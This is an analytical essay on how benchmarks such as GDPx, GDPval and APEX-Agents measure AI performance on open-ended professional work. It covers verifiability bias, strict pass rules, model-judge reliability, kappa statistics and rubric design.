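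Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present *GDPx*, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which they intend as a successor to GDPval. They chose domains where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, law, finance and software, and left out government, real estate and insurance. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

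In the finance example, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company, and the model must find the facts of the deal in about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report, adds that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance and that no model did in law.

Those zeros lower the overall score considerably. *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, on the French site menow.fr, explains that the score averages three attempts and weights all 11 domains equally. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0% overall with zeros in two domains, so it must have averaged 14.7% (12.0 × 11/9) across the other nine.

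The zeros in law and finance may reflect the supplier of the tasks rather than the profession, because a different company supplied the tasks for each of the two fields. The zeros could also reflect a failure of judgement, since those fields have fewer clear answers than chip design or software. According to Tamindir, the 14 suppliers also sell training data to AI companies, which gives them a commercial reason to show where models fail.

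### Projects judged case by case

CRUX's researchers give an agent a long real-world project, rather than a fixed set of tasks, and report what happened. They call this open-world evaluation. One project was to publish an iPhone app. Kirgis and colleagues took a similar approach with research projects. Such reports can describe a good decision that nobody had thought to put in a rubric, but a few projects aren't enough to estimate a success rate reliably.

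Researchers can also choose projects that suit them. In the comments on the CRUX essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, one reader predicts that evaluators will pick projects whose success is easy to see, such as releasing an app, and skip messier ones. The reader also asks how many categories of app the researchers tried first. If an agent succeeds in one category out of five, researchers who try five independently chosen categories have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of seeing at least one success. Reporting only that success would be accurate but misleading. Naming the projects before the agent starts and reporting all of them would remove most of this problem.

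The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad didn't have this problem because its organisers chose the questions for human contestants. Official judges gave a Google DeepMind system's written proofs 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, so expert grading of long free-form answers doesn't always produce low scores. But proofs are unusual free-form answers because mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. Proofs can take many forms, but the judges didn't have to decide whether a different theorem would have been more useful to prove.

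### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on open-ended professional work than on two checkable benchmarks, according to OpenAI's figures as listed by TheWhiteBox. It scored 84.9% on GDPval, which is graded by experts, compared with 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is graded by unit tests, and 84.4% on BrowseComp, which requires finding short answers on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index in the same month. Scores vary much more among tests of professional work than between GPT-5.5's checkable and expert-graded results.

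The apparent size of the bias therefore depends on which test supplies *O*. In the earlier example with invented shares, checkable tasks make up 90% of the benchmark and 30% of the job, so for a model with *V* = 0.83 the overstatement is 0.6 × (0.83 − *O*). Using GDPval's 85% for *O*, the benchmark would understate real performance by about one point, while using the Remote Labor Index's 4%, it would overstate it by 47 points. Neither substitution is strictly valid, since a win rate against a human differs from a pass rate, but the range shows that we can conclude little from the formula without a good estimate of *O*.

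Task length accounts for some of the difference. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. The average project in the Remote Labor Index takes a person four times as long as the average GDPval task. Scores on checkable work also fall as tasks get longer, an effect that METR's time horizons measure.

Scattered information also affects results, and Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this effect directly. They shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length by removing directions about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work and found it worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because the model struggled to work out the missing context.

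This experiment is more informative than a comparison between two benchmarks, because the underlying tasks stayed the same. It still doesn't isolate judgement, because although deciding how to approach a problem takes judgement, finding the right sheet in a workbook has one correct answer. AA-Briefcase doesn't isolate judgement either. If an email in the bike company's files mentions that the landlord in Aarhus has withdrawn the lease, a grader with a rubric can easily check whether the memo mentions it, even though finding that email among thousands may be very hard.

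Some benchmark builders also select tasks because models fail them. Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to create finance and cybersecurity tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. The APEX-Agents team used language models to make tasks harder. A low score on such a test partly reflects how the builders chose the tasks. Checkable tasks can be selected for difficulty too. FrontierMath, for example, includes unsolved mathematics problems.

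Safety filters also lower some scores, because a blocked answer counts against the model even if it could have done the work. Kan and colleagues say that filters sometimes block Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. When they leave out those three domains, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first, according to Tamindir.

### Passing every criterion

AA-Briefcase's figure of 3% counts only tasks on which the model met every criterion. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and the model has an 85% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 on about 4% of tasks (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039). If the grader averaged the criteria instead, the same work would score 85%.

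The pass rule also affects how quickly models appear to improve. If the chance of meeting each criterion rises from 60% to 70%, the full-pass rate stays below 0.1%, but if the chance rises from 85% to 95%, the full-pass rate goes from 4% to 36%. Under a strict rule, steady improvement can therefore go unnoticed for years and then look like a breakthrough.

Real criteria aren't independent. A model that misunderstands the folder will probably fail many criteria at once, and one that understands it may meet nearly all of them. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of meeting each criterion on seven tasks in ten and a 57% chance on the other three. It still meets 85% of criteria on average, but its full-pass rate is 0.7 × 0.97²⁰ + 0.3 × 0.57²⁰ = 38%. Readers can't work out either figure from the other alone.

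The strict pass mark doesn't fully explain AA-Briefcase's low results. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50% on the rubric, so even a lenient pass mark would have left about a third unsolved. Whether that is poor by human standards depends on how a professional would score under the same rubrics.

Benchmarks outside open-ended work also use the strict rule. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* shows that Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified require a submission to pass every test. The rule often suits software, because one wrong line of code can stop a program from working. It suits the cargo-bike memo less well, because some errors in a memo matter much more than others. A memo that omits one competitor's name is still useful, but one that overlooks the lease could mislead the board. A fair comparison of checkable and open-ended work would use tasks of similar length, with equally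 scattered files and equally demanding pass rules. The benchmarks in the table differ from one another in several of these respects at once.

### Tasks that are ready to start

In February 2026, Epoch AI published Brand and Burnham's criticism of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. Their main objection is that well-defined, relatively self-contained tasks leave out much of professional work. In all three benchmarks, the model gets one prompt and submits one set of files, so a client never changes the brief after seeing a draft.

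GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give the model little information beyond what it needs for the task. This is fairly natural for freelancers, who often know little about the client's business, but less so for employees. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham can't tell how realistic this clutter is. All three benchmarks separate the task from the company's wider policies and strategy, and their builders removed private information, which may have made the data simpler.

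For the cargo-bike company, someone has already decided that Denmark is the market to consider, that the board needs a two-page memo, and that these files are relevant. An employee might have questioned all three. She might remember that a warehouse abroad nearly bankrupted the company five years ago, which the files don't mention. A benchmark that supplies the files can test how well a model weighs the evidence in them, but not whether it would have looked for anything else.

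Another limitation is that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up part of what it was meant to forecast, which makes the task easier and more checkable than its author intended.

Brand and Burnham still expect AI to become more useful as scores on these benchmarks rise. They think that if scores were very high, professionals would delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking the results. That would be a large change in how people work, but it wouldn't mean that AI could replace a consultant or a lawyer. These benchmarks thus also have a selection problem, because their open-ended tasks are mostly ones that someone else has already framed.

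### The case that checkable scores predict the rest

The best argument against worrying about verifiability bias is that scores on checkable tests may predict performance on open-ended work well enough for researchers to spend little on expert graders.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index supports this argument. The index can combine many benchmarks into one number because their scores tend to rise together. METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale, also correlated closely with the index until METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. Epoch AI considers two explanations. Models may have a general capability, somewhat like the common factor psychologists find in human intelligence tests. Or developers may work separately on mathematics, coding and other fields before each release, so the scores rise together without a common cause.

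The two explanations lead to different expectations about the cargo-bike memo. If models have a general capability, a model that gets better at mathematics should probably get better at weighing consultants' reports too. If developers improve each field separately, memo writing will improve only if they work on it, and they may neglect it if it is hard to grade.

Some evidence suggests that models learn more than the particular tasks in their training. They have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also rebuild programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. In both cases, however, a program can check the answers.

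In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked for a related effect in METR's own tasks by rating them on 16 aspects of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works and whether a mistake is irreversible. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

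This matches the case in which *O* is lower than *V* but grows at the same rate, so that a benchmark overstates the level but measures the growth correctly. It is probably the strongest published evidence for that case, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. A program could score every task, and none rated above 8 out of 16 for messiness. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. The result shows that moderate messiness didn't slow progress on checkable tasks, but not whether the same holds when competent graders might disagree about success.

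GDPval, which is graded by experts, offers some evidence that performance on open-ended work has improved along with checkable scores. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the win rates of OpenAI's leading models rose roughly linearly over time. Those rates should have stayed flat if progress on open-ended work had stalled while checkable scores climbed. The Remote Labor Index is less encouraging, since Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both scored 4%, but a test on which nearly every project fails can't detect small improvements.

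### Why scores that rise together correlate

A high correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost all benchmark scores rise as developers release new models. In this invented example, a developer releases five models, and each takes a checkable test and an expert-graded one.

| Release | Checkable score | Expert-graded score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10% |
| Second | 55% | 14% |
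| Third | 70% | 18% |
| Fourth | 80% | 21% |
| Fifth | 90% | 24% |

The correlation is above 0.99, even though the checkable score rose 50 points and the expert-graded score rose only 14. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not the line's slope or height. If the expert-graded score always rose one point for every ten points gained on the checkable score, the correlation would still be perfect.

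Such a relationship would still be useful for prediction. A line fitted to these five models predicts that the next one, with a checkable score of 95%, will score about 25% with the experts. Researchers could quote 25% as a roughly correct estimate of its performance on open-ended work, but it would be a mistake to quote 95%. They would also have to keep grading some open-ended work by hand, because the relationship could change if the developer began training specifically for the checkable test.

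Shared timing can also create a correlation between unrelated abilities. If one team at a developer improves coding and another improves document layout, both scores will rise with each release even though neither team's work helps the other. Comparing models released at about the same time removes much of this effect. Researchers could also subtract the general upward trend from each test's scores, then check whether models that do unusually well on checkable tasks for their release date also get unusually high ratings from experts.

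GDPval's original results include two models released in August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Experts preferred Claude's work overall, although GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. One pair can't establish a pattern, but it shows that two models of the same age can differ in ways a checkable test would miss.

On GDPx, too, the leading model depends on the field. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI self-improvement, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering. Kan and colleagues attribute the biology result partly to weaker safety filters. A common factor may explain most of the difference between an old model and a new one but little of the difference between two leading models, which is what matters to someone choosing between them.

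### Rankings and levels

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks a good benchmark can establish the order of models, more than their scores. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) lists the external validity of model rankings among the topics on which research challenges conventional wisdom. A ranking has external validity if models keep the same order outside the test that produced it. In a well-known example from image recognition, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

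Flawed tests could guide research for decades partly because a developer choosing between two designs needs to know which is better, and a test that scores both 12 points too high still ranks them correctly. Hardt, who has studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their faults, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. Hardt (2025) also reports critics' complaint that competition over fixed tests gives a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people.

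Checkable scores can rank models correctly and still overstate how well they do expert-graded work. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a checkable test and 30%, 20% and 10% on expert-graded work. The order is the same, so the bike company could use the checkable test to choose which model to buy. But the best model fails 70% of the expert-graded tasks, and the company would need that figure to decide whether to let any model write to the board.

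*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, ranks models without measuring whether their work is good enough to use. Models work on the tasks with access to the web and a command line, and blind comparisons between their deliverables produce Elo ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. Brand and Burnham point out that the models compete only with each other, so the ratings can't be converted into a win rate against human work.

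Rankings of language models are also less reliable than those from the ImageNet era. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and outsiders can't tell how much of that material resembled the test. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that uneven exposure to test-like material skews comparisons and threatens the validity of rankings. A weaker model could rank first because its developer trained it on more of this material.

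Small tests add statistical noise. If GDPx consisted of 206 equally weighted pass-or-fail tasks, a score of 12% would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is more than the 1.1 points separating Claude Opus 5.5 from Gemini 4 Carbon. The actual scoring is more complicated, but the order of the top few models could easily change with another set of tasks. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 at 12.0% and GLM 5.3 at 2.7%, the bottom of the default leaderboard, is much less likely to be due to chance.

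## How reliably model judges and rubrics grade open-ended work

The best score on APEX-Agents, 30%, depends on the model judge and its rubric as well as on the quality of the agent's work. The judge may misread a criterion, or the rubric may contain the wrong criteria. Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its marks with a human expert's. Both use the same criteria, so the test can detect misreading but not a flawed rubric.

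### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a model judge and a consultant mark the same 100 criteria on a batch of market-entry memos and agree on 86. If each marked 80% of the criteria as met at random, without reading the memos, both would choose "met" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "not met" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would therefore agree on about 68 of the 100 criteria by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

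- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two graders, kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56. If each had marked only half of the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

Kappa therefore depends on the answers as well as on the graders. If later models write memos that meet 95% of the criteria, chance agreement rises to 90.5%. Graders who agree on 94% of the criteria then have a kappa of only 0.37, which is lower than before even though they disagree less than half as often.

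How much judges seem to agree can also depend heavily on the statistic used. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models mark about 2,400 criteria on answers to 200 medical consultations. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.999, which looks like perfect agreement, but an average kappa between pairs of judges of 0.439. They attribute the high alpha to a heavy imbalance between met and unmet criteria.

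That explanation is doubtful. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so an imbalance should lower it, as it lowers kappa. For yes-or-no marks, the two are usually close. An alpha of 0.999 would mean that the judges disagreed a thousandth as often as expected by chance, while a kappa of 0.439 means that they disagreed more than half as often. The 0.999 probably comes from a different kind of calculation or an error. Wang and colleagues call kappa the more conservative measure.

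They rely mainly on a third statistic, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It was 0.881 for the average of all six judges, but only 0.553 for a single judge. Averaging explains the difference. If one judge has reliability *r*, the average of *k* judges has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is 0.881 when *k* = 6 and *r* = 0.553. If a benchmark reports the panel's figure but uses only one judge, its grades are less reliable than that figure suggests.

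### Model judges and experts

Comparisons with human experts come mostly from law, finance and medicine. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 open-ended finance and law tasks from 182 professionals, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Some tasks call for a decision, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate, or which market to launch in. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three models grade GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks.

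In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly had three legal experts mark six models' answers to 50 questions on Chinese law. Wang and colleagues had a physician mark the 60 of their 200 consultations on which the model judges had disagreed most.

| Source | Work marked | Model judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Finance and law, 101 tasks | GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
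| Akyürek and colleagues | Finance and law, 101 tasks | o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Finance and law, 101 tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| Chen and colleagues | Chinese law, 50 questions | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.589 |
| Wang and colleagues | Medicine, 60 consultations | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.578 |

In the Chinese law and medical comparisons, a kappa of about 0.6 corresponds to agreement on about 79% to 80% of the criteria, so judge and expert differ on roughly one in five. The two experts in the finance and law comparison had a kappa of only 0.589 with each other, so by that measure o4-mini agreed with them as well as they agreed with each other. On macro F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, agreement between the experts was slightly higher, at 0.813 compared with 0.801 for o4-mini.

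Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can do on such a test. If every criterion has a right answer, half of the criteria are met, and graders make mistakes independently, two graders with error rates *e* and *j* have an expected kappa of (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 2*j*). Two equally accurate experts with a kappa of 0.589 would then each be wrong about 12% of the time, and even a judge that never made a mistake would have a kappa of only 0.77 with either of them. o4-mini's kappa of 0.603 corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, so on these assumptions it is about as reliable as one expert.

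Experts and model judges don't always make mistakes independently, though. If both accept a wrong clause because it is confidently worded, their shared mistake counts as agreement. Some criteria may also have no right answer. Two good lawyers can disagree about whether a letter warns the client clearly enough, and the model judge's grade can't match both of theirs.

Some disagreement may also come from haste, since Chen and colleagues paid each legal expert only about $1.50 per question to mark six models' answers against an average of 19 criteria. At that rate, one expert could mark all 18 models on the benchmark's 649 questions for about $2,900, roughly 2% of the $154,000 or so spent on the rubrics and reference answers. Careful marking would cost more, but once experts have written a rubric, the saving from using a model judge may be small compared with what the benchmark has already cost.

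People's ratings can also reflect things other than the work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to do three tasks with a language model after reading a page that overstated, understated or correctly described its ability. Those who read the overstated description rated the model higher, and after three tasks the gap was smaller but still there. How much people changed their minds depended on whether the model met their expectations, not on the quality of what they produced with it. The participants were ordinary users who knew, or thought they knew, which model they had, so the result is a good reason to remove labels before grading but weak evidence about experts who grade unlabelled work.

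All the values in the table are for single criteria. *Benchmark Factory* reports a small expert check of verdicts on whole pieces of work at Meta, where a GPT-5.5 grader compared models' code changes with the ones Meta's engineers had merged. The experts judged 40 of the 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. The grader was right 69% of the time if arguable verdicts count as wrong, and 91% if they count as right. Only one expert looked at each task, so the check doesn't show how often a second expert would have called the same verdicts arguable. The experts also read the grader's reasoning before rating its verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

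### Judging an interpretation

Most criteria in the legal and medical rubrics check whether an answer contains a particular point. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested a model judge on work with no list of required points. Five models wrote one sentence on what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the sentences on general qualities such as faithfulness, correctness and coherence. Four trained people rated a sample of 60 sentences, with three of them rating each one.

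The human raters' reliability was modest. The intraclass correlation was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single rater, depending on which quality was rated, and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three raters. The judge's ranking of the five models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, but with so few models a correlation that high would often arise by chance (p = 0.28). People ranked GPT-5.1 first, while the judge ranked it third. Both put the same two models at the bottom. Han and colleagues suggest using judges to discard weak models and people to choose among the rest.

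The largest disagreements between the human raters and the judge are more informative than the correlation between their scores. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this description 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said so. Another speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The human raters gave that description 2.22, and the judge gave it 5.

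In both cases the judge got the inference wrong. It penalised a reading that went beyond the literal wording but was obviously right, and accepted one that was on the same topic as the text but had little support in it. A judge making the same mistakes on the cargo-bike memo would mark down a writer who infers from the lease that the planned shop is impossible, and reward one who summarises the lease without drawing a conclusion.

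The judge was an old model by 2026, and it had no criteria specific to each excerpt. A newer judge might do better. The same judge might also do better with a list of what each speaker meant, but someone would have to interpret every excerpt to write that list before grading began.

### Order, length and family

A judge that compares two memos may favour whichever comes first. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which model judges of code were sensitive to order and gave inconsistent verdicts. If a judge picks the first of two equally good memos 60% of the time, a model whose memos always come first will win 60% of its comparisons against an equally good model. Showing the judge every pair in both orders brings the average back to 50% but doubles the number of judgements. Marking one memo at a time against a rubric avoids the problem.

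Judges' preference for long answers is harder to measure, because a longer answer may be better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers against rubrics. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to get higher marks, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet Claude's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as GPT's, and the two models' average marks were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks.

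The paper's explanation is that answers covering more of the rubric are both longer and better. This is plausible, but comparing two models can't confirm it. If Claude's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave a small bonus for length, the averages would also be equal. A cleaner test would be to pad the same answers with filler and grade them again.

Some other results suggest that rubrics and reference answers discourage padding. On the finance and law tasks, the models with the longest answers wrote almost twice as much as the best-scoring models. In *Benchmark Factory*, the grader rejected every submission that consisted only of padding the size of the real code change. That is reassuring about crude tricks, but padding is harder to catch in a memo that also contains the right points.

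The exam experiment also found no sign that judges prefer answers from their own model family. Judges from each family gave the two sets of answers average marks that differed by at most 0.012. But the judges had rubrics, and most questions had an official answer, so there was little room to favor answers from their own family.

Kappa alone can't rule out favouritism. The judge in the finance and law comparison, o4-mini, is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro ranked first in the final results. If most of o4-mini's overly high grades went to GPT-5's answers and most of its overly low grades went to Claude's, a single kappa for both models' answers would barely change. To detect this, researchers would need to report the two kinds of mistake separately for each model.

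Another check is to repeat the grading with judges from different model families. Chen and colleagues used a Qwen judge, and Qwen models took second and third place. Switching to judges from the GLM, Kimi and GPT families changed the order of only one or two of the 153 pairs among the 18 models, which is good evidence that family preference didn't determine the ranking. The judges agreed partly because the models differed so much, with scores ranging from 6% to 75%. Experts also marked six models whose scores were closer together, and their ranking matched the judge's on 90% of pairs.

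### What a judge's errors cost

Like faulty unit tests, a judge with the same error rates for every model makes the differences between models look smaller than they are. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. If a share *t* of a model's work is good, its expected score is 0.9*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*), or 0.2 + 0.7*t*. A model that does 50% of tasks well scores 55%, and one that does 60% well scores 62%, so a real difference of ten points is measured as seven.

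The number of tasks needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. With independent samples of tasks, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, this judge needs about 775 tasks per model to distinguish 50% from 60%, while a perfect judge needs about 385. If the builder knows the error rates, subtracting 0.2 from the score and dividing by 0.7 recovers the true level, but this also magnifies the noise, so it doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed.

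When half of the work is good, this judge has a kappa of 0.70 against the truth. That is higher than any value in the table of comparisons with experts, though the experts also made mistakes.

Errors on single criteria matter less when a grade adds up many criteria, because harsh and generous mistakes partly cancel. In the medical comparison, kappa per criterion was 0.578, but the judge's and the physician's rankings of whole consultations had a correlation of 0.888. The mistakes can't cancel this way if work must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each met criterion, independent of the others, a memo that meets all 20 criteria will pass only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

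Systematic grading errors threaten measurements of growth more than random ones do. In two further benchmarks described in *Benchmark Factory*, up to one verdict in six changed when the same grader ran again. Yet rerunning the grader accounted for almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of grader accounted for 11% to 24%. A grader from another model family scored the same work about 11.5 points higher but kept the models in the same order. If a benchmark's maintainers switched to that grader between two releases, the switch would look like a year's progress on some tests.

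Changing the judge can also change how models rank. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored one small Qwen model's medical answers above those of its reasoning version, 7.0 to 5.2, while GPT-OSS-120B scored the reasoning version higher, 10.6 to 8.1.

A judge's error rates can change when it grades a new model's work, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a new model does the same 50% of tasks well as the old one, but its bad work is more polished, so the judge passes 40% of the bad work instead of 20%. The score rises from 55% to 65%, although the new model does no more tasks well. The interview study gives some reason to worry about this, because its judge rewarded sentences that matched the topic and format but said little. To detect the problem, researchers would have to keep comparing the judge with experts on each new generation of models, since a kappa measured on GPT-5's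 answers may not hold for its successors.

### What the judge needs from a rubric

The judges in the exam experiment were highly consistent. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More expensive models graded no better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* attributes this to the rubric, by which it means the official answer plus any criteria and levels of achievement that the exam board published.

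The judges graded answers to 12 of the questions again with less guidance, to test whether the official answer or the criteria mattered. The intraclass correlation was 0.880 with both and essentially unchanged, at 0.888, with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and average marks rose by 7.4% of full marks.

The damage depended on whether a judge could work out the answer itself. On a mathematics question and a civics question, the judges distinguished between answers just as well as before. On questions where they needed the key, the spread of marks shrank to about a third of what it had been.

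*Benchmark Factory* reports a similar comparison for code. On one set of tasks, its grader passed between 64% and 73% of the solutions from each of four models when it had the engineers' merged change as a reference, and between 90% and 100% when it had only the task description. In both experiments, model judges without a reference were too lenient and less able to tell good work from bad.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the one in the exam paper's title. The judges could grade adequately without criteria, but not without a reference answer. They are good at checking whether a text matches a known answer, so they can grade written answers that a simple program would reject for their wording. The results don't show that they can grade work for which no answer exists.

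The experiment provides little evidence on that case. Only three of the 12 questions, all essays, had published criteria but no official answer. The judges gave the six writers' essays nearly the same marks, both with the full criteria, one of which had 26 levels, and with no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to see the differences. The experiment can't show which, because no human marked the essays.

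The criteria in the legal benchmarks usually contain the answer. In one question from *LEXRUBRIC*, a repairer, a mortgage lender and a pledge holder all have claims on the same car. One criterion awards ten points for ranking the repairer first, the lender second and the pledge holder third. A model judge can mark this without knowing any property law, because the person who wrote the criterion already made the legal judgement. This probably explains much of the agreement between model judges and experts on such rubrics.

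### The objection that rubrics restore the bias

If judges are reliable mainly when the rubric supplies an answer, rubrics may bring back the bias that open-ended tasks were supposed to remove. A rubric may split a piece of work into parts that a grader can check and leave out the rest. A benchmark could then contain only open-ended tasks and still measure only checkable qualities.

The rules for writing rubrics partly support the objection. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to cover exactly one aspect, to be true or false, and to be objective enough for most readers to agree on it. Chen and colleagues add that a criterion should not refer to other criteria or make the grader decide how far an answer meets it. These rules allow "Mentions that the two reports disagree" but exclude "Gives the disagreement the weight it deserves", which is closer to what the board wants to know.

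Adding up points can also give a high score to work with a fatal error. In the finance and law rubrics, the largest deduction for an error is ten points. Suppose a memo earns 81 of the 90 points on its rubric but recommends opening a shop that the lease forbids. After a ten-point deduction, it still scores 71 out of 90, or 79%, even though the head of strategy would reject it. FrontierCode's blockers, which reduce the score to zero, prevent this, but only for fatal errors that someone listed in advance.

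Defenders of rubrics can reply that experts choose the criteria and weight them. Giving the lease ten points and the competitors' names only two is a judgement about what is important, and a model that spends its two pages on the competitors will lose points. Rubrics can also reward restraint. One criterion in the finance and law set deducts points for discussing a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the question. Others cover how an answer handles uncertainty, and the legal experts in China agreed on standards for when an answer should ask for missing information.

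A list of yes-or-no criteria can test judgement, at least where the expert who wrote it foresaw what a good answer would contain. For a task with several good solutions, the expert can make criteria conditional on the recommendation, but has to think through every recommendation a model might make.

The reply also assumes that experts write the rubrics. In the medical project, a language model wrote them, using physicians' criteria for other cases as examples. The physician who checked them considered 90.7% of the criteria clinically meaningful. In a similar check in the finance and law project, a second expert endorsed 93.9% of the first expert's criteria. Both checks covered only the criteria already listed, so a rubric could score 100% while omitting the most important point. A second expert could check for omissions by writing a rubric for the same task without seeing the first, then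 counting what each left out. Omissions would matter even more where developers use the rubric as a training reward.

Some benchmark builders also filter their tasks in a way that could hide slow progress in judgement. For the Chinese law benchmark, the researchers graded answers from three Qwen models of different sizes and treated a question as suspect if the larger models didn't score higher. They revised the rubrics of those questions and dropped the ones that still failed to separate the models. They kept 649 of the 872 questions they had annotated. This is a sensible way to find careless rubrics, but if larger models were no better at some kind of judgement, good questions about it would also look defective.

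*Benchmark Factory* applies a similar rule to whole benchmarks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, a gap too small to satisfy the rule. The system then selected larger code changes, replacing 81 of the 96 tasks, and the scores became 67% and 59%. Such benchmarks also ranked GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.4, though neither model was used to build them, which is evidence that the rankings don't just reflect the choice of models used in construction. The benchmarks still can't be neutral evidence on whether newer models are better, because the builders rejected candidate benchmarks on which the newer models didn't do better.

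### Rubric totals and overall scores

The direct test of the objection is whether work with a high rubric total also gets high overall ratings from people. The agreement studies in law can't test this, because the experts graded on the same criteria as the model judge. The experts and the judge would agree just as often if those criteria didn't capture what makes the work good.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, come closer, using students' argumentative essays that human raters had already given overall scores. They compared several ways of using a model judge, including having it read the rubric and give a single overall score, and turning the rubric into a checklist and adding up the answers. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for numerical scores that counts large differences more than small ones.

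With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement was 0.447 using the checklist and 0.443 using a single overall score, so splitting up the rubric made almost no difference. The other judges gave mixed results. The checklist raised a small Llama model's agreement from 0.20 to 0.32 but lowered a larger one's from 0.48 to 0.38. For these essays, there is no sign that a checklist alone brings a capable judge closer to people's overall verdicts, or that it consistently does worse than a single score.

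Part of the gap between the judges' scores and people's scores came from how strictly they graded, since a judge can rank essays sensibly and still be too strict or too lenient. Hong and colleagues developed a method that fixes the checklist in advance, makes the judge cite evidence from the essay, and then uses 200 human-scored essays to learn how to convert the judge's marks to the human scale. With this method, GPT-4o's agreement with the human scores rose to 0.712. They report that converting the scale doesn't account for all of the gain.

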